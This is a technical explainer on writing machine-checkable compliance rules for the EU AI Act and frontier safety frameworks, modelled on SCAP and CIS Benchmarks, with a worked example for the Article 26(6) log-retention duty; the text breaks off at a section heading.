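# Machine-checkable compliance rules for the EU AI Act, on the model of SCAP and CIS Benchmarks

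## What are configuration checks, the AI Act and frontier safety frameworks?

A configuration check is a test that compares one setting on a computer with a recommended value. Security teams run hundreds of these checks, usually with a scanner, to find out whether their machines follow a published list of safe settings. One of the simplest checks is for minimum password length in Windows. *Enforcing Password Length via LGPE* shows how administrators can reach this setting through the Local Group Policy Editor. The machine passes the check if the scanner finds a value of 14 or more.

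The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also sets requirements that somebody has to show they have met, as do the safety policies that AI developers publish for their most capable models. Lawyers and engineers might be able to rewrite these texts as lists of tests, and parts of the Act look promising. Article 19 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, and a program can easily compare a retention period with that minimum. The period must also suit the system's purpose, which is harder to check. Article 15 requires the same providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A program cannot test a measured accuracy against that word because it is open-textured, meaning that applying it takes judgement case by case. How much of the Act a program could check depends largely on how many of its requirements resemble the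 six-month minimum and how many resemble the accuracy duty.

### Configuration benchmarks and SCAP

The password check comes from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit that publishes recommended settings for operating systems, cloud services and other products. Volunteers from companies, universities and government agree on the entries by consensus. The list for one edition of Windows Server has about 289 items in *CIS Windows Server 2012 R2 MS L1 v3.0.0*, the version that the security company Tenable distributes for its scanner. The entry next to password length covers password age, and the recommended value is "365 or fewer days, but not 0". Windows treats 0 as "never expires", so without the last three words a machine whose passwords never expire would pass.

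CIS gives reasons for its values. Tenable's *CIS DC SERVER 2012 Level 1 v3.0.0.audit*, a companion file for the servers that manage logins, explains that a long phrase makes a much stronger password than eight or ten random characters and is easier to remember. It also tells organisations to adjust the minimum length to their own needs. An older Microsoft page, *Minimum password length*, also recommends 14 characters, saying this is long enough to resist brute-force guessing and short enough to remember. Fourteen was also the highest value the setting then accepted, so the recommendation may reflect that limit as well as security reasoning.

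In such an entry, "Minimum password length is 14 or more" is a rule, meaning one testable statement. The number 14 is its threshold, and the argument about long phrases is its rationale. The check is the procedure, automatic or manual, that decides whether a machine meets the rule, and the evidence is the stored record of what the scanner found. A profile is a selection of rules for one kind of system or user. CIS's "Level 1" profile, for example, is a baseline that most organisations can adopt without much disruption. A rule usually implements a looser written requirement, such as "use strong passwords", which security people call a control. An obligation is a duty that a law or a published commitment places on a named actor.

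Coverage is the share of obligations that have a check, and it is easy to confuse with the share of checks passed. If a law contains 100 obligations and 10 have checks, a system can pass every check while the other 90 obligations remain untested.

A checklist written for administrators to read needs a standard format before scanners from different companies can run it. The Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP) provides common formats for checklists, tests and product names, so that one file of checks works in many tools. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SCAP, and its *Security Content Automation Protocol* (2016) describes it as a suite of specifications for expressing, exchanging and processing information about security settings and vulnerabilities in a standard way. Route Fifty's *NIST releases guide to security automation protocol* (2010) attributed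 SCAP's wide use partly to the White House budget office, which required federal agencies to check their desktop computers with SCAP-capable products. NIST's *SCAP 1.3* lists that version as final, and in June 2026 the agency was still developing version 1.4.

The word "benchmark" has different meanings in security and AI. CIS and security engineers use it for a list of recommended settings, which a machine either complies with or doesn't. AI researchers use it for a fixed set of tasks or prompts for measuring a model, such as a collection of exam questions. The model gets a score, and somebody still has to decide what score is good enough. Calling the first a "configuration benchmark" and the second a "model test suite" helps avoid confusion.

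### How the AI Act is built

The Act's duties depend on risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* distinguishes four levels, and most AI systems fall into the lowest, which has little or no regulation. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

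High-risk systems have the fullest list of requirements. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, gives the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. An AI system used as a safety component of a medical device, a lift or another product under the EU laws in Annex I is high-risk if the product needs a third-party safety assessment.

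Articles 8 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. The provider must run a risk management process (Article 9), govern the training and testing data (10), draw up technical documentation (11), build in automatic logging (12), give deployers usable instructions (13), design for human oversight (14) and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). Other articles require the organisation to run a quality management system, register in an EU database, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. This assessment is the Act's nearest equivalent to a scan, and for most Annex III systems the provider carries it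 out alone.

Even a technically correct rule is of little use if it doesn't say who it applies to, because the AI Act gives providers and deployers different duties. The Commission's definitions page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A firm that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer that sorts applications with it is a deployer. The employer must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls, but it does not have to write the technical documentation.

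The transparency duties in Article 50 apply more widely than the high-risk rules. According to *AI Act update*, a briefing from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and synthetic text, images, audio and video must carry machine-readable marks. These marks are one of the few things the Act itself requires that a machine can detect.

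The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, including the large language models behind most chatbots. Their providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some models also pose systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread at scale and damage, for instance, public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

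National market surveillance authorities enforce most of this. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises systems built on such a model when both come from the same company or corporate group, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the amended articles, gives the maximum fines:

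- for a prohibited practice, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover
- for breaches by providers, deployers and others of most of their remaining duties, €15 million or 3%
- for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request, €7.5 million or 1%

Each maximum is the higher of the two figures, or the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. Providers of general-purpose models face a separate maximum of €15 million or 3%. The fine for misleading information matters to anyone who generates compliance reports automatically, because a company that gives an authority a wrong report on request may have committed an infringement even if its AI system is in order.

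### The 2026 amendment and the current timetable

Lawmakers amended the Act before its largest part, the high-risk duties, took effect. Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. It moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. According to its recitals, the original dates were unworkable because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

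The dates below come from the regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the extra time for older general-purpose models, which comes from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
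| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems marketed before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models marketed before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
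| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

As of December 2026, the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models apply, but Articles 8 to 15 do not. A company that tests its hiring software against Article 15 today is preparing for a future requirement. The amendment also postpones the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. While it was still a proposal, the Council of the EU explained that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so even high-risk duties elsewhere in the Act have no practical effect before then. The final text postpones the same sections.

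A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Software that works out a company's obligations therefore needs the date the first unit of a system went on sale and a record of what has changed since.

The amendment changed duties as well as dates, which sometimes changes what a check must establish. Article 4 used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support the development" of it, and need not guarantee any particular level. A check would have had to establish what employees know under the old wording, but training records may well be enough under the new one. The new ban on intimate images is harder to check.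 It covers systems built for that purpose, but also systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible and which lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, a phrase that is very open to interpretation.

Some article numbers also changed. Article 10(5) used to permit processing sensitive personal data to detect bias, and a broader version of that permission is now in Article 4a. Any rule written before July 2026 that cites Article 10(5) refers to a paragraph that no longer exists. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every addition and deletion, and anyone with an older catalogue of rules will need a comparison like this.

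### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since revised their documents.

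Commitments in frontier safety frameworks typically have an if-then form. If testing shows that a model has reached a stated capability, the developer will put stated safeguards in place before going further. For example, a developer might commit that if a model could substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the developer will protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft and block such help in the released product.

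Configuration benchmarks have conditions too. The CIS list for login servers applies only if the machine is a login server, which a scanner can establish instantly. In a frontier safety framework, the condition can be harder to check than the response it requires. For example, developers cannot directly measure whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, so they have to estimate it from proxies, such as scores on a model test suite or the results of a trial with volunteers.

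These policies were purely voluntary at first, but two legal regimes now refer to them. One is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk commit to writing such a framework, following it and giving it to the AI Office. Signing is optional, and the recitals of the EU's amending regulation describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". In particular, these codes give no presumption of conformity, the legal benefit of following a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal). A provider can still rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, and the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, according to the articles reproduced on Eduverse.

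The other is a California statute, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But developers still choose most of the content, and a precise threshold gives the attorney general much more to enforce than vague wording does. That gives developers a reason to write vaguely, which makes the frameworks harder to turn into checks.

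## How do SCAP and CIS turn a written control into an executable check?

SCAP uses two main languages. The Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) describes the checklist, including the rules, the reasons for them and links to the controls they come from. The Open Vulnerability and Assessment Language (OVAL) gives the instructions a scanner follows to inspect a machine. *The Security Content Automation Program (SCAP)* (Quinn, Mell and Kent, 2006) shows how the two fit together, using minimum password length on Windows XP as an example. The document was a draft, and its 8-character minimum looks dated now, but later versions of SCAP still use both languages.

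### From a control to a test

The example starts with control IA-5, "Authenticator Management", in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. IA-5 covers passwords and other means of proving identity, but it is too general for a scanner to check. Someone has to decide that it implies a minimum password length, and that 8 characters is enough for an ordinary office computer. The formats don't help that person decide, but they make the decision easy to find afterwards.

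Once somebody has made it, the decision becomes an XCCDF rule with the name MinimumPasswordLength-8. The rule has a title, a description, a reference to IA-5, a weight for scoring and a pointer to a check. Its rationale sits inside the description: longer passwords are harder to guess and crack, but also harder to remember. It has no severity and no fix. In the specification for XCCDF 1.2, Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, define separate fields for all three. (Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) updated the text the following March.) With those fields filled in, a simplified version of the password rule might look like this, where the severity and the fix are illustrative:

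```
title:       Minimum password length is 8 or more
rationale:   Longer passwords are harder to guess and crack
severity:    medium
references:  NIST SP 800-53, control IA-5
platform:    Windows XP SP2, 32-bit
check:       OVAL definition oval:gov.nist.1:def:20
fix:         Set "Minimum password length" to 8 or more
```

The check line is only a pointer, and the real test is in a separate OVAL file. Definition 20 in that file has two conditions. The machine must be running the 32-bit edition of Windows XP with Service Pack 2, because the password test may not be valid on anything else. It must also pass the password test, which OVAL builds from three smaller parts:

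- an object, the part of the machine to inspect (here the password policy)
- a state, the condition it should meet (a minimum length greater than or equal to a variable)
- the variable, which holds the number 8

Quinn and colleagues admit that this might seem unnecessarily complex, but they argue that authors can reuse the parts. For example, the same password-policy object can be used in a test of password complexity. Most people can also use a definition without knowing how it works inside.

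The drawback is that the threshold is far from the words that describe it. Authors who change the value also have to change the definition's title and description, with a comment beside the variable as a reminder. If an author raises the minimum from 8 characters to 12 but forgets to change the text, the scanner will test for 12 while its reports still give the minimum as 8.

An OVAL definition evaluates to "true" or "false", which the scanner must convert to "pass" or "fail". The conversion depends on the class of definition, because "true" means that the machine complies if the definition is about a setting, but that the machine has the flaw if the definition is about a known software flaw. *The Technical Specification for the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP)* (Waltermire, Quinn and colleagues, 2018) specifies the conversion for SCAP 1.3.

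Linking a check back to its control has also caused problems. Quinn and colleagues wrote the control identifier "IA-5" into both the XCCDF rule and the OVAL definition, in case somebody used one file without the other. By SCAP 1.3, NIST strongly discouraged embedding these identifiers, because authors had to correct their files whenever NIST revised them. Waltermire and colleagues recommend giving each setting a permanent identifier from the Common Configuration Enumeration and looking up the matching controls in a data feed that NIST maintains. A catalogue of AI Act rules would probably need something similar, because amendments can move provisions, as the 2026 amendment did with Article 10(5).

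NIST published version 1.4 of SCAP in June 2026 in *Technical Specification for the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP)* (Prisaca, Quinn and colleagues, 2026).

### Profiles, tailoring and platforms

An eight-character password may be long enough for an office computer but too short for a server that holds sensitive records. Quinn and colleagues therefore define profiles that combine three impact levels (how much harm a breach would do) with four environments: large enterprises, small or home offices, older "legacy" systems, and specialised systems at high risk of attack. They exclude two of the twelve combinations because a specialised high-risk system will not have a low or moderate impact level. Of the ten remaining profiles, the four high-impact ones select a rule that requires 12 characters, and the other six select the 8-character rule.

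Under this design, an organisation that wants a minimum of 10 characters has to write a new rule. XCCDF also lets the author put the threshold in a named value that each profile can change. The draft does this for the account lockout period, which is how long a user cannot log in after entering too many wrong passwords. The suggested value is 15 minutes, and one profile raises it to 30. The author has also set limits of 10 and 30 minutes to prevent users from choosing an unreasonable value.

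This could suit laws that set a minimum and leave the rest to circumstances, as Article 19 of the AI Act does for how long logs are kept. A rule could set a minimum of six months and let each provider enter a longer period where the system's purpose calls for it. The scanner would then test the logs against the provider's figure, but somebody else would still have to judge whether that period was suitable.

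Changing a checklist to fit local needs is called tailoring. Users can select or deselect rules, replace values, or change other properties, such as a rule's weight in the score. XCCDF 1.2 lets them save the changes in a separate tailoring file, which leaves the original checklist and any digital signature on it intact. The results must identify the tailoring file that the scanner used. Otherwise, a machine that met every rule could look the same as one whose owner had deselected the rules it failed. Checklist authors can also prohibit changes to a rule, which Waltermire and colleagues suggest for rules that are integral to compliance.

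A rule also needs to apply to the right products. SCAP identifies products with standard names from the Common Platform Enumeration, such as a name for one edition of Windows. Under SCAP 1.3, the scanner compares the platforms named in the checklist with a list of the relevant products on the machine, which it can produce by running small inventory checks. If nobody has written an inventory check for a product, the scanner cannot fully establish whether the rules apply.

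### Checks that a person has to answer

Scanners cannot check some facts, so SCAP has a third language, the Open Checklist Interactive Language (OCIL), which presents questions to a person and turns the answers into results. Under SCAP 1.3, authors should prefer OVAL wherever it can do the same check correctly. Waltermire and colleagues give several examples of checks that need OCIL: software with no interface that OVAL can use, a serial number on the outside of a device, and whether a user has attended a recent security training session. A check of the AI Act's literacy duty might use a question very similar to the one about training. OCIL answers appear in the same report as OVAL test results, even though the only evidence for an answer may be a person's word.

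An XCCDF rule can combine several checks with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a rule could require that logging is switched on (an OVAL test) and that somebody reviews the logs every week (an OCIL question). Many legal duties mix technical and human checks like this, so it matters what result the rule gives when only one of them has been answered.

Suppose the scanner confirms that logging is on but does not support OCIL, so the question about weekly reviews comes back as "notchecked". Waltermire and colleagues write that a check joined by "and" passes only if all of its parts pass. But under the truth table that scanners must follow, a pass combined with "notchecked" is a pass. The report would show that the machine met the rule, although nobody had established whether anyone reads the logs. Splitting the duty into two rules would avoid this, because the report would list the unanswered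 half separately.

### Result values and scoring

XCCDF 1.2 defines nine possible results for a rule. The right-hand column shows how each affects the score in the specification's scoring models.

| Result | Meaning | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| pass | The machine meets the rule | Counts as passed |
| fail | The machine does not meet the rule | Counts as not passed |
| error | The check could not finish, perhaps because the scanner lacked permission | Counts as not passed |
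| unknown | The tool met a problem, such as output it could not interpret | Counts as not passed |
| notapplicable | The rule concerns another platform or an absent feature | None |
| notchecked | The rule has no check, or the tool cannot run it | None |
| notselected | The profile does not include the rule | None |
| informational | The check only collects information for an auditor | None |
| fixed | The machine failed, and a tool or person then corrected it | Counts as passed |

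An "error" result lowers the score and a "notchecked" result doesn't, even though both leave it unknown whether the machine meets the rule. If eight of ten equally weighted rules pass, the score is 80% when the scanner lacks permission to finish checking the other two, but 100% when those two have no check.

The specification has four ways of calculating a score. The default model scores each group of rules separately and then combines the groups. At each level it takes a weighted average:

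score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here, s is the score of each rule or group, from 0 to 100, and w is its weight. Both sums exclude items with no countable result. The flat model ignores groups, adds up the weights of the rules that passed, and reports this total with the highest possible total. The flat unweighted model does the same but treats every non-zero weight as 1. The absolute model gives 1 if every applicable rule passes and 0 otherwise.

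These scores can differ widely for the same machine. Suppose a checklist has two groups of equal weight, one with a single rule that fails and one with nine rules that all pass. The default score is 50, the flat and unweighted scores are both 9 out of 10, and the absolute score is 0. If the author raises the failed rule's weight from 1 to 10 and leaves the others at 1, the flat score falls to 9 out of 19. The default score stays at 50 because the failed rule is alone in its group, and the unweighted score stays at 9 out of 10. Quinn and colleagues warned that unweighted scores could mislead because a trivial rule counts as much as a critical one.

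Even the absolute model doesn't show whether rules went unchecked. Its score is 1 whenever the flat score equals the highest possible total. Read literally, this rule gives a perfect score to a checklist on which the scanner evaluated no rules, because both numbers are zero.

When a rule covers many similar items, its author must also choose how the scanner reports them. If one user account out of ten has a bad setting, the scanner can report nine passes and one failure, or a single failure for all ten accounts. OVAL cannot report the accounts separately, so rules that rely on it give the single failure. A company with one non-compliant AI system among ten would face the same question about its compliance report.

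Auditors can change a result by hand. In the specification's example, a scanner fails a machine because the access restrictions on part of the Windows registry differ from those the rule expects. An auditor finds that the restrictions are tighter than required and changes the result to a pass. The file keeps the old result, the new one, the reason, the time and the name of the person who authorised the change. The change also breaks any digital signature already on the results, so a recipient can detect it.

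### CIS recommendations and the items left out of the score

CIS calls each entry in its lists a recommendation. The main fields are easy to match with the parts of an XCCDF rule:

- The title gives the setting and the recommended value, such as a minimum password length of 14 or more.
- The profile shows whether the entry belongs to the Level 1 baseline or only to the stricter Level 2.
- The rationale explains the value.
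- The assessment status is either "Automated" or "Manual".
- The audit procedure tells an administrator how to check the setting.
- The remediation procedure tells the administrator how to correct it.

CIS labels a recommendation "Automated" if a tool can fully evaluate it to a pass or a fail, and "Manual" if a person has to carry out any of the steps. It used to call these "Scored" and "Not Scored", but changed the names to reduce confusion about what they meant. CIS stresses that manual recommendations are just as important as automated ones.

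CIS's scanner, CIS-CAT Pro, calculates its percentage score from the automated recommendations alone, so the manual ones have no effect on it. If a list has 150 automated recommendations and 50 manual ones, a machine that meets all 150 automated ones scores 100%, even if nobody has checked the other 50. Its true compliance could be anywhere from 75% to 100%.

Now imagine a second machine that fails three automated recommendations, but whose administrators have checked all 50 manual ones and found that it meets them. It scores 98%, and its owner knows that it meets 197 of the 200 recommendations. Anyone comparing only the percentages will prefer the first machine, even though its owner can vouch for only 150.

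When CIS announced the new names, it also promised to show every manual recommendation in the scanner's reports, which should make the gap easier to see. But at that time the scanner's JSON output contained only the automated recommendations that had failed, so a dashboard built on it would have omitted the manual ones. The same could easily happen with AI Act reports, where the duties that need human judgement are likely to be among the most important.

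According to a CIS support page, some recommendations labelled "Automated" have no test yet, and the scanner reports them as "Manual". Counting the "Automated" labels in a CIS document can therefore overstate how much of it the scanner will check.

### Shared rules and different readings of the same requirement

Organisations often have to follow several overlapping security policies, and the open-source project ComplianceAsCode tries to avoid writing the same rule for each of them. The project's *Contributing with XCCDFs, OVALs and remediations* explains that each rule has its own folder with a short text file, the OVAL checks and the scripts that can correct the setting. The project's software converts these into XCCDF. Each rule should deal with a single configuration change. For example, one rule requires a separate disk partition for temporary files, so that administrators can set tighter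 restrictions on the partition, which can help protect the programs that use it.

A rule's references can point to many policies, including NIST's catalogue, the US health privacy law HIPAA, the payment card industry's standard and a CIS list. The text file can also use a logical expression to limit a rule to certain machines. For example, "grub2 & !(shadow-utils | ssh)" limits it to systems that have the GRUB2 boot loader but neither shadow-utils nor ssh.

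The project also keeps control files, which list a policy's requirements, connect each one to the shared rules that implement it, and give it a status such as automated, manual or partial. Unlike a list of rules, a control file includes requirements that have no rule. Measuring coverage of the AI Act would require a similar list of every obligation, including those that nobody has managed to test.

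When a change in policy or products makes a rule obsolete, ComplianceAsCode usually keeps the rule in its published files while the products it applies to are still in use, with a warning that names the replacement. Deleting it at once would cause problems for organisations whose tailoring files refer to it. Even so, an organisation that has switched off the old rule will probably need to switch off the new one too.

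Sharing rules between profiles can make a check stricter than the recommendation it tests, as Red Hat's *Differences between CIS benchmarks and SCAP Security Guide rules* describes in detail. Red Hat, a Linux company, uses the SCAP Security Guide, the rule collection that ComplianceAsCode produces, for both CIS profiles and the US military's Security Technical Implementation Guide (STIG). The STIG requires settings to be explicit, while CIS may accept unchanged safe defaults. Red Hat generally writes the shared rules to the stricter standard, so a machine can meet a CIS recommendation and still fail Red Hat's check for it.

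For example, CIS's own check for a risky kernel module (an optional component of the operating system) passes if the module is absent from the machine. Red Hat's check still fails unless a configuration file explicitly disables the module. Red Hat says it requires this because a later version of the product could change the default, and because an explicit line in a file gives an auditor something to see.

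Some checks also differ in whether they test current settings or those that will apply after a restart. For restrictions on a disk partition, CIS checks the ones in force now, while Red Hat checks the file that sets them at startup. An administrator who corrects the running system but forgets the file will pass the CIS check today and lose the protection at the next restart.

A stricter check can be less accurate. For encryption settings, Red Hat's check requires a custom policy module with a particular name, so a correctly configured machine can fail because its administrator chose a different name. The CIS check inspects the full list of algorithms in force, which Red Hat accepts is generally more accurate. Red Hat's check has the advantage of confirming that the company's automatic fix has worked.

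CIS's and Red Hat's checks also differ when the software they cover isn't installed. If a machine has no GNOME desktop, CIS's checks of the desktop's settings return "pass" and Red Hat's return "notapplicable", which changes the percentage score. Suppose a list has ten rules, one of them about the desktop, and the machine passes eight of the others and fails one. The score is 9 out of 10, or 90%, if the missing desktop counts as a pass, and 8 out of 9, or about 89%, if it is left out.

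These disagreements are all about computer settings, which are far more precise than most legal duties. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would raise some of the same questions. If a provider's storage service keeps logs for a year by default, a CIS-style check would probably pass, but a Red Hat-style check would fail until the provider set the period explicitly. Both would be reasonable ways to test for "at least six months", so whoever writes the rule has to choose one and record why.

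### How much of a catalogue can a scanner check?

How much a scanner can check depends heavily on what the catalogue contains. A configuration benchmark is mostly a list of settings, so a scanner can usually check a good part of it. CIS supplies machine-readable content for more than 80 of its benchmarks. A control catalogue such as SP 800-53 also covers what people and organisations do, and a scanner can check much less of that.

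The password example shows the difference within one small area. Quinn and colleagues list seven controls on identification and authentication, IA-1 to IA-7. IA-1 concerns policy and procedures. A program could check whether a policy document exists, but not whether it is good or whether anyone follows it. The draft illustrates its profiles with eleven sample rules. Seven of these belong to IA-5 and cover matters such as password length, age and complexity, but none of them would detect two employees sharing a password.

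This makes it hard to say when a control counts as automated. IA-5 has seven checks in the sample, yet parts of it may remain untested, and Quinn and colleagues distinguish between controls that a profile checks fully and those it checks only partially. Counting every control with at least one check would give a much higher figure than counting only the controls a scanner could assess completely. The same would be true of counting AI Act articles.

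The figure would also change over time. CIS says its scanner cannot evaluate some recommendations because no script or command can check them reliably, and others because the developers haven't written the test yet. Writing more tests would shrink only the second group, so an AI Act catalogue should record which reason applies to each obligation without a check.

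## How is an article of the AI Act broken into rules?

A single article of the AI Act often contains several duties, so the first step is to separate them. Article 26 covers deployers of high-risk systems and has twelve paragraphs. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 26*, paragraph 5 alone contains five duties. The deployer must:

- monitor how the system operates, using the provider's instructions
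- where relevant, give the provider information for its own monitoring after sale
- tell the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions
- stop using the system in that case
- tell the provider about any serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities

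Searching for the word "shall" would not reliably find these duties. The word appears seven times in the paragraph, but three of those uses introduce something else: a fallback for when the deployer cannot reach the provider, an exception for sensitive police data, and a provision that treats financial institutions as meeting the monitoring duty if they follow their own sector's rules. The second duty on the list has no "shall" of its own.

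The next step is to answer the same questions about each duty. For the last one on the list, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who owes it? | The deployer |
| When does it apply? | When the deployer has identified a serious incident |
| What must the deployer do? | Inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
| By when? | "Immediately" |
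| What are the exceptions? | Police forces need not share sensitive operational data |
| What evidence would show it? | The messages, their times, and a record of when the deployer identified the incident |

A program could use this evidence to confirm that the provider was informed first and to calculate the delay. A person would still have to decide whether a delay of five hours counts as "immediately".

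The rule also needs a rationale, which often comes from the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before a law's first article. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site, describes them as the legislature's reasoning. They are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. For example, the 2026 amendment shortened the registration form for systems listed in Annex III that their providers consider not to be high-risk. According to the recital on this change, the shorter form is more proportionate, but registering these systems remains crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Anyone who later wants to delete the registration rule can read there why lawmakers kept the duty.

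### The six-month log rule

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, as far as those logs are "under their control". They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The 2026 amendment did not change this wording. Written like an entry in a configuration benchmark, the duty might look like this:

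```
id:            AIA-26-6-log-retention
title:         Deployer keeps automatic logs for at least 6 months
source:        Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, Article 26(6),
               text as at 27 July 2026
who:           Deployer of a high-risk AI system
applies from:  2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I)
               Older systems: after a significant design change
               Older systems for public authorities: 2 August 2030
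               at the latest
condition:     The deployer controls at least some of the logs
requirement:   Keep those logs for the required period
values:        minimum = 6 months
               purpose_period = entered by the deployer
               other_law = a period entered by a lawyer, or "none"
rationale:     Logs help people to notice risks and to monitor
               the system (Article 12(2))
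evidence:      Deletion settings, date of the oldest log,
               signed answers to the manual questions
check:         Partly automatic
```

The rationale for keeping logs comes from another article. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists the purposes of logging: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and helping deployers monitor the system in use. These purposes explain why logs should exist but not why the minimum retention period is six months, whereas CIS's entry for password length gives a reason for its number.

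Before the check can run, people must specify which log stores the deployer controls, how long the system's purpose requires logs to be kept, and whether another law sets a different period.

```
if the duty does not yet apply to this system:     return notapplicable
if any of the three answers is missing:            return notchecked
if the deployer controls none of the logs:         return notapplicable

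required = the longer of (minimum, purpose_period)
if other_law is not "none":
    required = other_law

for each log store that the deployer controls:
    start = the latest of (first use, date the duty began,
                           today - required)
    if the store deletes logs sooner than required:  return fail
    if the store's oldest log is later than start:   return fail
return pass
```

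Suppose an employer starts using CV-sorting software on 1 March 2028, and keeping its logs for six months is long enough. On 1 May the logs only have to go back to 1 March, because there was nothing to log before then. On 1 December they have to go back to 1 June.

The check looks at both the settings and the stored logs because somebody may have deleted logs by hand even though the setting is correct, or an administrator may have switched to 30-day deletion this morning while the archive is still full. Looking at each store also helps with a common gap in evidence. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the particular AI system and that somebody knows how to retrieve its logs.

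The check still gives wrong results in some cases. If nobody used the software in the first week of June, the oldest log might date from 8 June, and a compliant employer would fail. If August's logs have disappeared but June's remain, the employer would wrongly pass. A better version could compare the number of logs with the number of applications the software processed.

This check doesn't cover what the logs contain, so a store with one uninformative line a day could pass it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The catalogue would therefore need another rule, addressed to the provider, about what the system logs.

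### What the log check leaves to people

The phrase "under their control" is the hardest to turn into a rule. Many employers will use CV-sorting software that runs on the vendor's servers. An employer probably controls the logs if it can set the deletion period, and probably doesn't if it never sees them. It is less clear whether an employer controls logs that it can download but cannot stop the vendor from deleting.

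Article 19 gives providers a matching duty, which is also limited to logs under their control (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). If the vendor and the employer each say that the other controls the logs, both checks return "notapplicable" and the logs may be lost without either check failing. A tool that held both parties' answers could detect the contradiction.

People also have to choose a log retention period that suits the system's purpose. An employer might choose a year so that the logs still exist if a rejected applicant complains. The program can enforce the chosen period, but it cannot check whether an employer entered six months after careful thought or because it was the minimum allowed.

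Other laws can lengthen or shorten the log retention period. Data protection law limits how long organisations may keep personal data, but usually gives no number, so a lawyer has to work out the limit. The possibility of a shorter period is a good reason to copy the Act's exact wording from an official source. An online version from the software company INNOQ limits the exception to laws or instructions that "require a longer retention period". The official text says "unless provided otherwise", which could also cover a law that requires earlier deletion. A programmer working from INNOQ's version would probably use the longest period, and the check would then fail a deployer that obeyed a law requiring it to delete its logs after four months.

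Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. They would probably need their own profile.

### Other duties with a date, a number or a required document

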